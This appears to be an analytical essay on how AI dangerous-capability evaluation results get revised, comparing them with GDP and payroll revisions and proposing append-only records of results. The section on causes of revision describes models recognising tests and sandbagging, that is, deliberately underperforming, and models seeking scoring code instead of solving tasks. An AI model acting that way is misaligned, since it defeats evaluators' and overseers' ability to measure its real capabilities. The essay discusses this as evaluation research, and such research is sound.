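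### When the report needs an update

The Code sets these deadlines:

| Event | Company's duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model goes on the EU market | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| A deliberate change to the model triggers an update | Repeat the full risk assessment and update the report | Before the changed model is available |
| Something else materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Update the report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
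| The model remains among the company's most capable on the market | Provide an updated report | At least every six months |
| The company approves an update | Give the AI Office access to it | Within five business days |

A company can deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay.

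The European Commission lists further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and serious incidents as examples of grounds for an update. It also lists major improvements in evaluation methods and any other sign that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. Better elicitation can therefore trigger an update even if the model has not changed.

Whether a changed evaluation result requires a company to update its report depends on the company's safety argument. AISI's estimate of the length of hacking tasks one recent model could complete rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the token budget increased twentyfold. A company that had called such a model safe because it couldn't complete hour-long hacking tasks would have to update its report, but a company that had relied on its safeguards might not.

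The rule also lets companies leave most inflated scores in place, because a correction that lowers a score rarely undermines a claim that the model is safe. METR's correction of March 2026 was a downward one. If companies updated their reports only when the Code required it, most recorded revisions would be upward, and anyone who used the record to estimate the usual size of a revision would get a figure that was too high.

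The six-month update could catch the missing corrections, but a company can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace this one within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The Code doesn't settle whether the first exception applies when better testing reveals a capability the model already had. A company might argue that it does, because the capability has not changed. The AI Office could reply that the Code lists more computing power at the time of use among the ways capabilities change.

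### Version numbers, old values and publication

Every updated Model Report must include a changelog, with a version number and a date, that describes how and why the report changed. Readers could then tell whether a report is from before or after a correction, which they cannot do from METR's "1.1" label because it stayed the same.

The changelog does not have to repeat the old values. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release, but they must also keep those descriptions up to date. A company could meet both requirements by overwriting an old score with a new one. The old score would then remain only in the earlier versions of the report that the AI Office had received, if the office kept them.

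The public sees much less than the AI Office, which gets the Model Report without redactions apart from any that national security law requires. The company has to publish a summary of the report and its updates only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms but need not contain individual scores or the changelog. The AI Office could therefore hold every version of a result while everyone else sees only the company's latest summary.

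The Code makes it easier for outside testers to publish their own revisions. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model counts as no riskier than one already assessed as safe. A company cannot use its disclosure procedure to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. METR disclosed no such limit on OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports on OpenAI models.

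### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.

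The Act has no matching rule for evaluation results, so a developer does not have to reissue the report if a better test doubles an unchanged model's score. The Act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that keeps repeating a score it knows is wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it follows the Californian law closely and appears to leave the same gap.

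### STREAM: a standard for a single report

Laws and codes leave much of the detail to evaluators, and voluntary standards try to fill it in. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The points measure how well the developer reported a test, so a poor test can still score well if the report describes it fully.

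The criteria most relevant to revisions cover the model version, the elicitation and the scoring:

| Subject | Minimum for half a point | Added for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any matched the released model, and which safeguards were on | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the developer tested only other versions |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and any scaffold or fine-tuning | Detailed methods, including token or time limits and the data used for fine-tuning |
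| Answer format and scoring | The format of the answers | Unusual scoring details and any departure from the test designer's method |

Further criteria cover who or what graded the answers, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty, and results under other test conditions. A developer that met all the criteria would give later testers most of what they need for a bridging run. Reporting the token limit is especially useful because many of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked omitted it.

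None of the 28 criteria requires a developer to record later revisions. The closest one requires the report to include a prediction of how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if the developer will release the weights. The criteria don't require anyone to check these predictions later.

STREAM's scope partly explains why it has no criterion for listing changes to a report. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for one document at a time, excluding information published elsewhere, because they wanted readers to find all the evidence in one place. That is a reasonable aim for a report on release day, but a list of changes would fit within the same document. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it, so they could add a criterion for such a list.

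### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three reports from that spring against STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the researchers assessed the report independently before all three agreed on a grade. They then sent the grades to the companies for comment.

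All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison does not show whether the companies tried to follow it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write the standard and acknowledge that others might grade some items differently.

Of the 23 applicable criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the three reports included an example test question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

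No single test came close to the combined best. Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria on its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 on a set of long-form questions. All three companies reported on the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and only the other two gave human scores.

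The virology test also shows how a missing explanation can hide progress. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single choice (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
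| All correct choices (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. The questions also differed slightly between the two versions, so the format may not explain everything.

SecureBio's 44% and OpenAI's 59% measure different things, so the first does not correct the second. The important change is in the comparison between the models, which went from no difference to a difference of nine percentage points. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's original report, so OpenAI could only have told readers how its method compared with that recommendation by updating the report.

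### An audit of academic papers

Academic papers have the same problem with dates and versions, and there are far more of them. The *Frontier Lag* audit searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. It kept 18,574 of 112,303 candidates and had the full text of 4,766 of those. Very few of these papers would count as dangerous-capability evaluations, but policymakers and journalists use such papers as evidence of what AI can do.

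Gringras and Salahshoor registered the audit's main hypotheses in advance. They used a language model to extract the details of each paper. They could not afford human coders for the whole collection, so they compared its output with that of other language models on a sample of 150 papers. They scored each tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and subtracted that score from the score of the best model available at the time of the test.

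The median gap was 10.85 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The gap grew by about 5.5 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that normal peer-review delays could account for only about a quarter of it. Price is another likely cause, since a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

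Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests. The audit used an assumed date for the rest. If that date is too late, the audit compares the model with stronger competitors that did not yet exist when the researchers tested it.

By a rough calculation, at the pace of progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, a date eight months too late would add about seven points, nearly two-thirds of the median gap. This suggests treating the size of the gap with caution. The finding that the gap is growing is more reliable, because it held when Gringras and Salahshoor varied their assumptions about the missing dates.

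Other missing details make the results hard to interpret. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Stricter journals may do better. An earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which *Frontier Lag* cites, found that 50.9% reported the test date.

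### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, now in version 1.2. It covers the details that determine which system the researchers actually tested:

- the exact model snapshot and the date of the test
- the type of access, such as a free or paid account
- the reasoning mode and how much effort the model could use
- tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings

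Journal editors would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three core items: the model's identity, its reasoning mode and a "declared frame", which presumably means how broadly the authors intend their claim to apply. The test date is not a core item, which is surprising because the audit itself had difficulty with missing dates. Including it would take authors almost no effort.

VERSIO-AI is meant to supplement existing guidelines, such as those for clinical trials of AI, so that authors do not have to complete another form. Like STREAM's criteria, the details it lists describe one test at one time. They would let a reader identify what a first result measured, which is necessary for interpreting a later one, but they do not record how the result changes over time.

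### Change logs in practice

STREAM has no criterion for change logs, so the comparison of the three 2025 reports did not record whether they had any. In 2026, at least one major system card did. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated log, and METR keeps one for its time horizons. Both organisations used their logs that year for corrections that changed published figures:

| Date | Correction | Reason in the log | Old values in the log |
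|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | METR lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% | Mistake in the curve fitting | No |
| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI changed Astra's scores on a medical test, HealthBench | Wrong configuration in the earlier runs | No |

Readers of METR's or OpenAI's log learn that a figure changed and why, but they need an old copy of the page to find out by how much. With effort, they can use METR's public data and code to reconstruct more of its revision history than they can of OpenAI's. The EU Code's changelog rule would not require either organisation to include the old values, even if it applied to both.

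A log of a company's own corrections would omit outside results like SecureBio's. OpenAI's o3 report had no mistake to correct, but someone who read only that report would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Companies could add a short note when a credible outside test materially changes the conclusion a reader would draw, but they would then have to judge which tests deserve a mention and would have an incentive to choose the flattering ones. A fixed rule, such as listing every later result from the test's designer or a government institute, would leave them less discretion.

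### Publishing revisions without helping attackers

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A full biology question might contain part of a method for making a pathogen, and a complete account of elicitation might show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave out such details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. For example questions, they suggest blacking out the pathogen's name and the key steps while leaving enough to show how hard the question is.

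Publishing a revised result can create risk. If a developer announces that a new scaffold has doubled a model's score on a bioweapons test, attackers learn that a better method exists, even if the announcement does not describe it. The risk is greatest for open-weight models because the developer cannot withdraw them.

If a company keeps a revision secret, however, businesses and governments that rely on the old score will continue to use protections designed for a weaker model. Outsiders also cannot check whether the company withheld the revision because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

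A revision record mostly needs the date, the checkpoint label, the old and new scores and a general reason such as "longer runs" or "corrected scoring", which would rarely help anyone carry out an attack. The exact prompts, tools and training data might help an attacker, so a developer could give those to a regulator or an independent institute instead of publishing them. In the rare case where the new score alone is dangerous, the developer could publish a dated notice that the old score is no longer valid, give the new score to the institute, and add it to the public record once safeguards are in place.

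This arrangement works only if the outside body has enough staff and independence to check what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter had doubts about staffing. In July 2025 they recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and that the Commission change its hiring rules to attract technical experts. An understaffed office could receive all versions of every Model Report and still not notice that a result had changed.

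## How evaluation revisions differ from statistical revisions

Even a fully staffed office would have to work out what each changed result meant. Some of these changes resemble the revisions BLS and BEA make, but others have no counterpart in economic statistics.

| Result | What changed | Direction and size | Did testers re-run the same model? | Is the old figure still available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
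| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer-overflow tests | Tools, reasoning and retries | Up, 0.05 to 1.00 | Yes | Yes, in Meta's paper |
| GPT-4 Turbo, advanced memory-corruption tests | Repaired tasks | Down, 0.76 to 0.55 | Yes | Yes, in the same post |
| InterCode-CTF, DeepMind and Palisade | Model, agent and puzzles | Up, 29% to 95% | No | Yes |
| AISI's 80% horizon for one recent model | Token budget | Up, about 40 minutes to 4 hours | Same runs, cut off at two budgets | Yes |
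| Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" | Checkpoint | Up, 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 | No | Yes |
| METR's version 1.1 | Tasks and software | Both, from −57% to +55% | Yes, for 14 of 33 models | Yes |
| METR's March correction | Curve fitting | Down by up to 20% for recent models | No new runs | Yes, but not in the log |
| Astra's cyber classification | Amount of evidence | Up, from "cannot rule out" to Critical | Unknown | OpenAI never published the August scores |
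| Practical part of one biology task | Coding of the notebooks | Up, 21% to as much as 41% | No new trial | Yes |

The figure rose in six of the nine cases. In three of those six, the model probably stayed the same: Project Zero's buffer-overflow re-run, AISI's larger token budget and the recoded biology trial. The decreases came from changes to tasks, software or statistics, and none came from better elicitation.

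### A quantity that moves

GDP for a past quarter is a fixed quantity that later information doesn't change. Leaving aside changes of definition, BEA's four estimates of US GDP for January to March 2026 were all estimates of the same number.

What people can get a model to do is not fixed in this way, because it depends on the methods they know and can afford. Take one checkpoint, m, and keep the tasks and the scoring rule the same. Let C(m, b, t) be the best performance of m by any method known at time t and costing at most b:

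C(m, b, t) = max S(m, x), over all methods x known at time t that cost at most b.

S(m, x) is the score that m would average with method x over a very large number of runs, so it contains no luck.

Project Zero's results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show how the maximum works. Before the repair, the model scored 0.60 on the advanced memory-corruption tests with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Glazunov and Brand (2024) then doubled the total step limit to 640 per task in two ways. Forty attempts of up to 16 steps gave a score of 0.68, and 20 attempts of up to 32 steps gave 0.76, apparently on the same tasks. C depends only on the better method, so at that budget it was about 0.76 or higher, ignoring luck.

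C cannot fall over time while the model stays available and unchanged, because people can still use the old methods after new ones are discovered. Suppose that in January the best method costing up to $10 scores 30%. If someone discovers a method in June that scores 45% for $8, C rises to 45%. If the new method scores only 25%, C stays at 30%. C also cannot fall as the budget rises, since someone with $100 can choose to spend $10.

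This argument assumes that people remember old methods and that the methods do not become more expensive. The second assumption is less certain than it seems. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies price-index methods to AI services. None of its twelve per-task intervals excluded zero, so it did not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task was rising or falling. Measuring b in tokens or computing power avoids this problem.

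The model also has to remain available. If a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer get anything from it, so C falls to zero for them. A retrained model is a new m, even if it keeps the same name. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so C for an open-weight model can keep rising for years after release.

A developer that uses a low score to argue that a model is safe, in what Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case, is making a claim about C. The test estimates C at the evaluator's budget on the day of the test, but the argument has to hold at an attacker's budget for as long as anyone can use the model. C may be much higher at that budget and at a later date.

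### Do revisions only go up?

Evaluators never observe C directly. A published result X differs from it in two ways:

X = C − d + e.

The shortfall d is the performance that testers missed because they did not use the best known method within the budget. It cannot be negative. The error e covers everything that can make a score wrong in either direction, such as luck, broken tasks, undetected cheating and faulty statistics. The revision from a first result to a second is then:

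X₂ − X₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (e₂ − e₁).

If the model, tasks and budget stay the same, C stays the same or rises. The shortfall usually shrinks, because testers keep whatever worked. The error can rise or fall, and its change can outweigh the other two.

In an invented example, a model's actual capability, C, is 40% at the time of the first test. The testers miss 5 points through weak elicitation, but faulty tasks add 10, so they publish 45%. A year later, new methods have raised C to 46%. Better testers miss only 3 points and repair the tasks, so they publish 43%. The published figure has fallen by 2 points although C has risen by 6.

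Published estimates can therefore be revised down, even though C can only be revised up. GPT-4 Turbo did not get worse at exploiting software when Project Zero repaired the tasks, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 did not lose ability when METR lowered its estimated time horizon by 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the January changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. New tasks also define a different C, so comparing results across versions of a suite does not test whether C can fall.

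If testers change only the elicitation method and always keep the higher result, published scores never fall, but they can rise above C. Suppose an evaluator tries ten methods on 50 tasks, with one attempt per task, and every method has a true success rate of 40% on every task. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 51% on average. If the evaluator tests that method again, its score will probably drop back towards 40%. A best-known-method series needs this repeat test because otherwise the models with the most test runs will have the most inflated scores.

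*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar bias on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Companies could test models privately and publish only their better results. Companies with closed models tended to score higher, and their scores appeared to rise with the number of models they released. This may be because better-funded companies build better models, but choosing the best of many results would produce the same pattern.

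### News, noise and lower bounds

If first releases are lower bounds, readers can predict that revisions will probably be upward, so the revisions are not news in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense.

If revisions raise figures on average, this can appear as a positive constant in Mankiw and Shapiro's regression, even if the slope is zero because the size of the revision is unrelated to the first score. They found a positive constant only in the small GNP revisions between 45 and 75 days, but it could be large for capability scores.

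Suppose that four models first score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that better elicitation raises these scores to 32%, 48%, 64% and 80%. The revisions are +12, +8, +4 and 0 points, which fit the line

R = 16 − 0.2X₁.

A reader who sees a first score of 50% should then expect a revised score of about 56%.

Noise also gives a negative slope, but here the slope is negative because a model with a high score has less room to improve. Evaluators can tell the two apart by repeating the original method, since a lucky score will tend to fall on the repeat, whereas a gain from better elicitation appears only when the method changes.

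Readers can also predict a revision better if they know how fast the score was rising when the token budget ran out. Suppose a model gained 3 points when its budget doubled from 25 million to 50 million tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling added roughly the same number of points, so a re-run with 200 million tokens, which is two more doublings, would probably add about 6. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

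One upward revision may also be a reason to expect another. Mankiw and Shapiro cite a study by the economist William Nordhaus, which found that successive revisions to forecasts on subjects from nuclear generating capacity to the macroeconomy typically went in the same direction. This means the forecasters had not made full use of what they knew. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score also rose in stages, from 0.16 with Meta's prompt to 0.60 with Naptime and 0.76 with longer attempts, so a second result can still be a lower bound.

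Anyone who uses a first result to decide on safeguards should allow for later improvement in the model's performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets one developer's "safety buffer" as such an allowance and recommends that the developer explain which improvements and forecasts it used to set the buffer. It also notes that users can often improve a reasoning model just by giving it more computing power, so the buffer may need to be larger for such models.

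Evaluators can build some of the allowance for missed elicitation into the test. Shah and colleagues propose giving people who test safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in more effort. A capability test could likewise use a larger budget than the expected attacker has. Evaluators should report any further allowance beside the measured score, because adding it to the score would make later revisions impossible to interpret. The allowance doesn't cover errors that made the score too high, so evaluators still have to check for those.

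### Why the known revisions have no reliable average

The size of the allowance is harder to determine than its direction. Averaging the revisions in the table at the start of this section would be a mistake, even if they shared a unit, because most of the testers had reason to expect a higher score. Project Zero thought Meta's tasks were unrealistically hard, Palisade suspected that earlier studies had missed some of the models' ability, and AISI knew that its cap lowered scores.

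Testers can overestimate the average revision if they choose which models to re-run by looking for signs of weak elicitation. Suppose better methods would raise the published scores of 80 models by 2 points and those of another 20 by 30 points, for a true average revision of 7.6 points. Testers have time to re-run only ten models, and eight of the ten they choose come from the group with large gains. The average revision for those ten is 24.4 points, more than three times the true average.

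Selective publication can also make revisions look too small. Attackers who find a better method have no reason to publish it, and a developer may not disclose an embarrassing increase. Because there are biases in both directions and their sizes are unknown, nobody can correct the average revision for them.

METR's January update is the closest thing to a systematic re-estimate, because METR chose models mostly for their availability and relevance to the trend, regardless of whether it expected their scores to rise. For the seven models compared earlier, the average change in the 50% horizon is +4% using the arithmetic mean and −4% using the geometric mean, which suits ratios better because a doubling and a halving cancel out.

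The seven changes are also far from independent, because all came mainly from the same new tasks. METR (2026) notes that models' performance is correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimates for individual models. Because of the same correlation, seven revisions from one change of tasks provide much less information than seven separate re-tests would.

Official statistics mostly avoid selective revision because agencies revise the figures for every month or quarter on a schedule. The OECD's public database of first releases and revisions lets agencies study the size and direction of their revisions and find problems in how they compile the figures. Evaluators could create a small equivalent by picking ten old results at random each year, re-testing those models with current methods, and publishing every result, including those that didn't change.

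### Causes of revision with no counterpart in GDP

A random sample would still leave out models that their developers had withdrawn. Statistical agencies can revise a quarter's GDP figure for decades, but a closed model's score can become permanent within a few years.

An unrevised figure can still be wrong. The Richmond Fed gives the US unemployment rate as an example of a series that stays as first reported, including the faults of the survey behind it. An old evaluation score may likewise be unrevised because it was right, because nobody rechecked it, or because nobody could.

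Models can also react to the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) notes that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer could train a model to do this, or the behaviour could arise without anyone intending it. Employers can misreport their payrolls, but BEA does not change the economy's output by measuring it.

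Sandbagging would increase the shortfall d if C counts what the model does in ordinary use as well as in tests. The score would rise later if testers removed the clues that revealed the test or fine-tuned the model until it made a full effort. Extra tokens and retries might not raise the score, because a model can hold back on every attempt. A score that has levelled off is therefore weaker evidence of a model's limit if the model showed signs of recognising the test. Recognising the test can also raise a score, for example if a model looks for the scoring code instead of solving the task.

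*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes a way to avoid most of these clues. Evaluators take real conversations from production, have the unreleased model write new replies, look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they measure the rates in real traffic the same way and compare them with the estimates.

This procedure fits the GDP analogy unusually well because the rate of misbehaviour in a given month's traffic is a fixed quantity, so later data can settle whether the first estimate was right. The procedure generally did better than traditional evaluations in the paper's tests. But it measures what a model tends to do for ordinary users. Ordinary traffic cannot supply a final figure for what a determined attacker could get from the model, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure.

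Leaked tasks distort scores in a different way. If a developer trains a new model on published solutions, the model's score will be too high from the start, and it will fall if testers later drop the leaked tasks. A leak can also raise an old checkpoint's score. With web access, the same model may fail a puzzle in March and pass it in September because somebody posted the answer in between. This would look like a gain from elicitation unless testers read the transcripts.

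Exposure varies within METR's task suite. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), solutions are public for all five RE-Bench tasks, 28 of 157 tasks in a larger set of software problems, and one of 66 very short tasks. Each public listing asks developers not to train on the material, but METR cannot enforce this. Excluding the public tasks somewhat lowered many recent models' 80% time horizons. This could be because the models had trained on those tasks or because fewer tasks remained.

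Finally, developers often evaluate their own models. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the tools for checking AI models come from the same commercial environment as the models and are shaped by the same competitive pressures. This could bias results in either direction. A low score on a dangerous capability can let a developer avoid expensive safeguards, while a high cyber score can help it sell a model to defenders. The developer also chooses the checkpoint, decides whether to test again, and usually controls what it publishes. Governments also have an interest in good economic news, but BLS and BEA announce their release dates in advance, so they cannot skip a bad quarter without anyone noticing.

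### Is the comparison with official statistics worth making?

*Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (Long, 2026) comes close to comparing evaluation revisions with statistical revisions. It treats public results, which people often read as a final leaderboard, as a "selective time series" shaped by reporting rules, benchmark revisions and missing data. Its evidence comes from repeated archives of two general benchmarks, LiveBench and Open LLM Leaderboard v2. These benchmarks do not specifically test dangerous capabilities, but the problem of missing and revised results is the same.

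There is a reasonable case against borrowing from economics, which has far more revisions to study. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (2008) already divided the research on revised economic data into five areas, including forecasting and monetary policy, and *News and noise in G-7 GDP announcements* covers data from seven countries. Evaluators have only a handful of revisions, many of them for models that developers replaced within a year. These revisions also have no common unit, so evaluators cannot average a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 with a rise from 40 minutes to four hours.

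Evaluators mainly lack second results for the same model and test. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index that *Frontier Lag* used, already has scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks. Evaluators cannot yet apply the news and noise tests to dangerous capabilities with any confidence, but they can start keeping the data that those tests need. If they wait, some models will no longer be available to test again.

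When a model is soon replaced, revising its results is less useful for decisions about that model, but not for decisions about its successor. If a new scaffold doubles last year's score, the developer has learned that its method was weak and that this year's score may be too low for the same reason. With dated records, researchers also don't have to fill gaps with later data. In *The Price of Intelligence*, 66% of the per-task observations are dated before July 2026 but use token counts measured later. This is practical, but it cannot show how token use changed in the meantime.

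Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method for placing models on a common scale even if they never took the same test. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then links them with an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number for capability is "over-simplified". This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, because a model can be unremarkable in general and unusually good at virology. Epoch AI's index also uses METR's time horizons as an input, so it isn't an independent check on them.

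Most decisions do not need a common unit. A developer that wants to know how far its cyber score might rise can look at the size of past revisions to cyber scores, in percentage points. Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is more useful here than the index. Epoch AI lists the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, so the repaired test does not overwrite the faulty one.

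A harder problem is that evaluators have no defined population of tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can check its sample of employers against tax records that cover almost all of them, but nobody has a list of every hacking task or research problem to sample from. METR writes that updating its task suite highlighted the need to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Until evaluators do this, they can report how much a score changed on a given set of tasks, but not how much closer the revised score is to the model's general ability.

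## How to store and compare versions of a result

To report how much a score changed, an evaluator needs both scores and the conditions under which each was measured. The simplest way to keep them is a record that evaluators add to but never overwrite. To correct a figure, an evaluator adds a new entry that names the entry it replaces. Anyone can then rebuild the results as they stood on a given date by ignoring every entry published later.

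### What each entry contains

Each entry names a quantity, such as a 50% time horizon in minutes, and gives its value. Six fields describe the test: the checkpoint, task-suite version, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. The statistical code and the interval describe the calculation. The test date and the publication date are separate because months can pass between them. The last two fields give the cause of any change and the status of the entry, which can be:

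- first: the first published value for this checkpoint and quantity
- revised: a new value after new runs or a change of method
- corrected: a new value after the evaluator fixed a mistake
- withdrawn: the evaluator no longer stands behind the value and has no replacement

The status restarts at "first" for each new checkpoint, so AISI's April and May results for Mythos Preview would both be marked "first". To withdraw a result, the evaluator adds an entry that gives the reason and leaves the value blank, so that people who relied on the old figure can see that it was withdrawn and why.

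Reporting checklists already include most of the fields about the test, but the number of attempts needs more detail because it can vary from task to task. METR typically runs a model eight times on each task, but it reports success rates of 83% and 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on two tasks. Neither rate is possible with eight runs, but they fit five successes in six runs and six in seven.

The interval should be stored with its confidence level and the random seed, the number that lets someone repeat a random calculation exactly. METR has published three intervals for the first horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (109 to 1,225 minutes, 110 to 1,268 minutes, and 104 to 1,285 minutes), each with the same estimate of 289 minutes. METR calculates its intervals from random samples of its results, which probably explains the differences, but without the seed a reader cannot rule out a change in the data.

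### A complete record for Claude Opus 4.5

The table below arranges METR's results for Opus 4.5 by vintage. Each column is one entry in the record, headed by its publication date.

| Field | 19 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | First | Revised | Corrected |
| 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 293 minutes |
| 95% interval | 109–1,225 | 170–729 | 161–639 |
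| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 42 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Checkpoint | "Claude Opus 4.5" | "Claude Opus 4.5" | "Claude Opus 4.5" |
| Task suite | 1.0 (170 tasks) | 1.1 (228 tasks) | 1.1 (228 tasks) |
| Scaffold | Not named; ran in Vivaria | Not named; ran in Inspect | Same runs as January |
| Token budget | Not given | Not given | Same runs as January |
| Attempts per task | Typically 8 | Typically 8 | Same runs as January |
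| Scoring rule | Pass or fail; cheating fails | Pass or fail; cheating fails | Same runs as January |
| Statistical code | Logistic fit with penalty (C = 10) | Logistic fit with penalty (C = 10) | Penalty negligible (C = 100,000) |
| Test date | Not given | Not given | No new runs |
| Cause of change | – | New tasks, software and runs | Mistake in the curve fitting |

The December figures come from a METR statement quoted in a LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The March figures come from *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), which took them from a copy of METR's data on 21 March. Donahue's figure for Opus 4.6, 719 minutes, matches the 11 hours 59 minutes that METR gives for that model. The 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 rounds to the 4.9 hours that Metavert lists.

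When the sources don't give a value for the table, an entry marked "not given" is more useful than a plausible one that might be wrong. Neither METR's January announcement nor its results page gives a token budget or test date for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR tested most models in its own modular-public scaffold. But METR now lists several scaffolds that it chooses among, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so entering modular-public for Opus 4.5 would be a guess.

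Keeping both horizons in the record lets readers see a change that isn't visible in the 50% horizon alone. The 50% horizon ended within 2% of where it began, while the 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes to 49. In December, someone using the 80% horizon to judge how long a job Opus 4.5 could do reliably would have underestimated the length by almost half.

The record should also include the evaluator's doubts. METR said in December that it did not think the upper limit of more than 20 hours reflected what Opus 4.5 could do, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out high values. The later upper limits, about 12 hours and then 11, support that judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported both the first estimate and the warning. If every entry had a permanent identifier, articles could cite it and readers could look up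 later values.

METR's bridging result for the model, 270 minutes on the old tasks in the new software, also needs an entry. It was never the headline figure, so a record of only headline figures would omit it.

### Three comparisons

With several models in the record, readers can compare them in three ways. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | First release | January 2026 | March 2026 |
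|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 137 | 214 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 | – | 224 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 293 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 870 | – | 719 |

Comparing the first releases of results shows how strong each model looked when it was new. The first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was three times that of Opus 4.5. Those figures are the right ones for judging how Anthropic or a government reacted in February 2026. They are less suitable for measuring progress, because METR changed its tasks and software between the two releases. First estimates of payrolls are easier to compare over time, since BLS collects them in much the same way each month.

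To find out how much better one model is than another, readers should use the latest vintage of results for both. In the March figures, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. The drawback is that the latest vintage leaves out every model the evaluator did not re-estimate.

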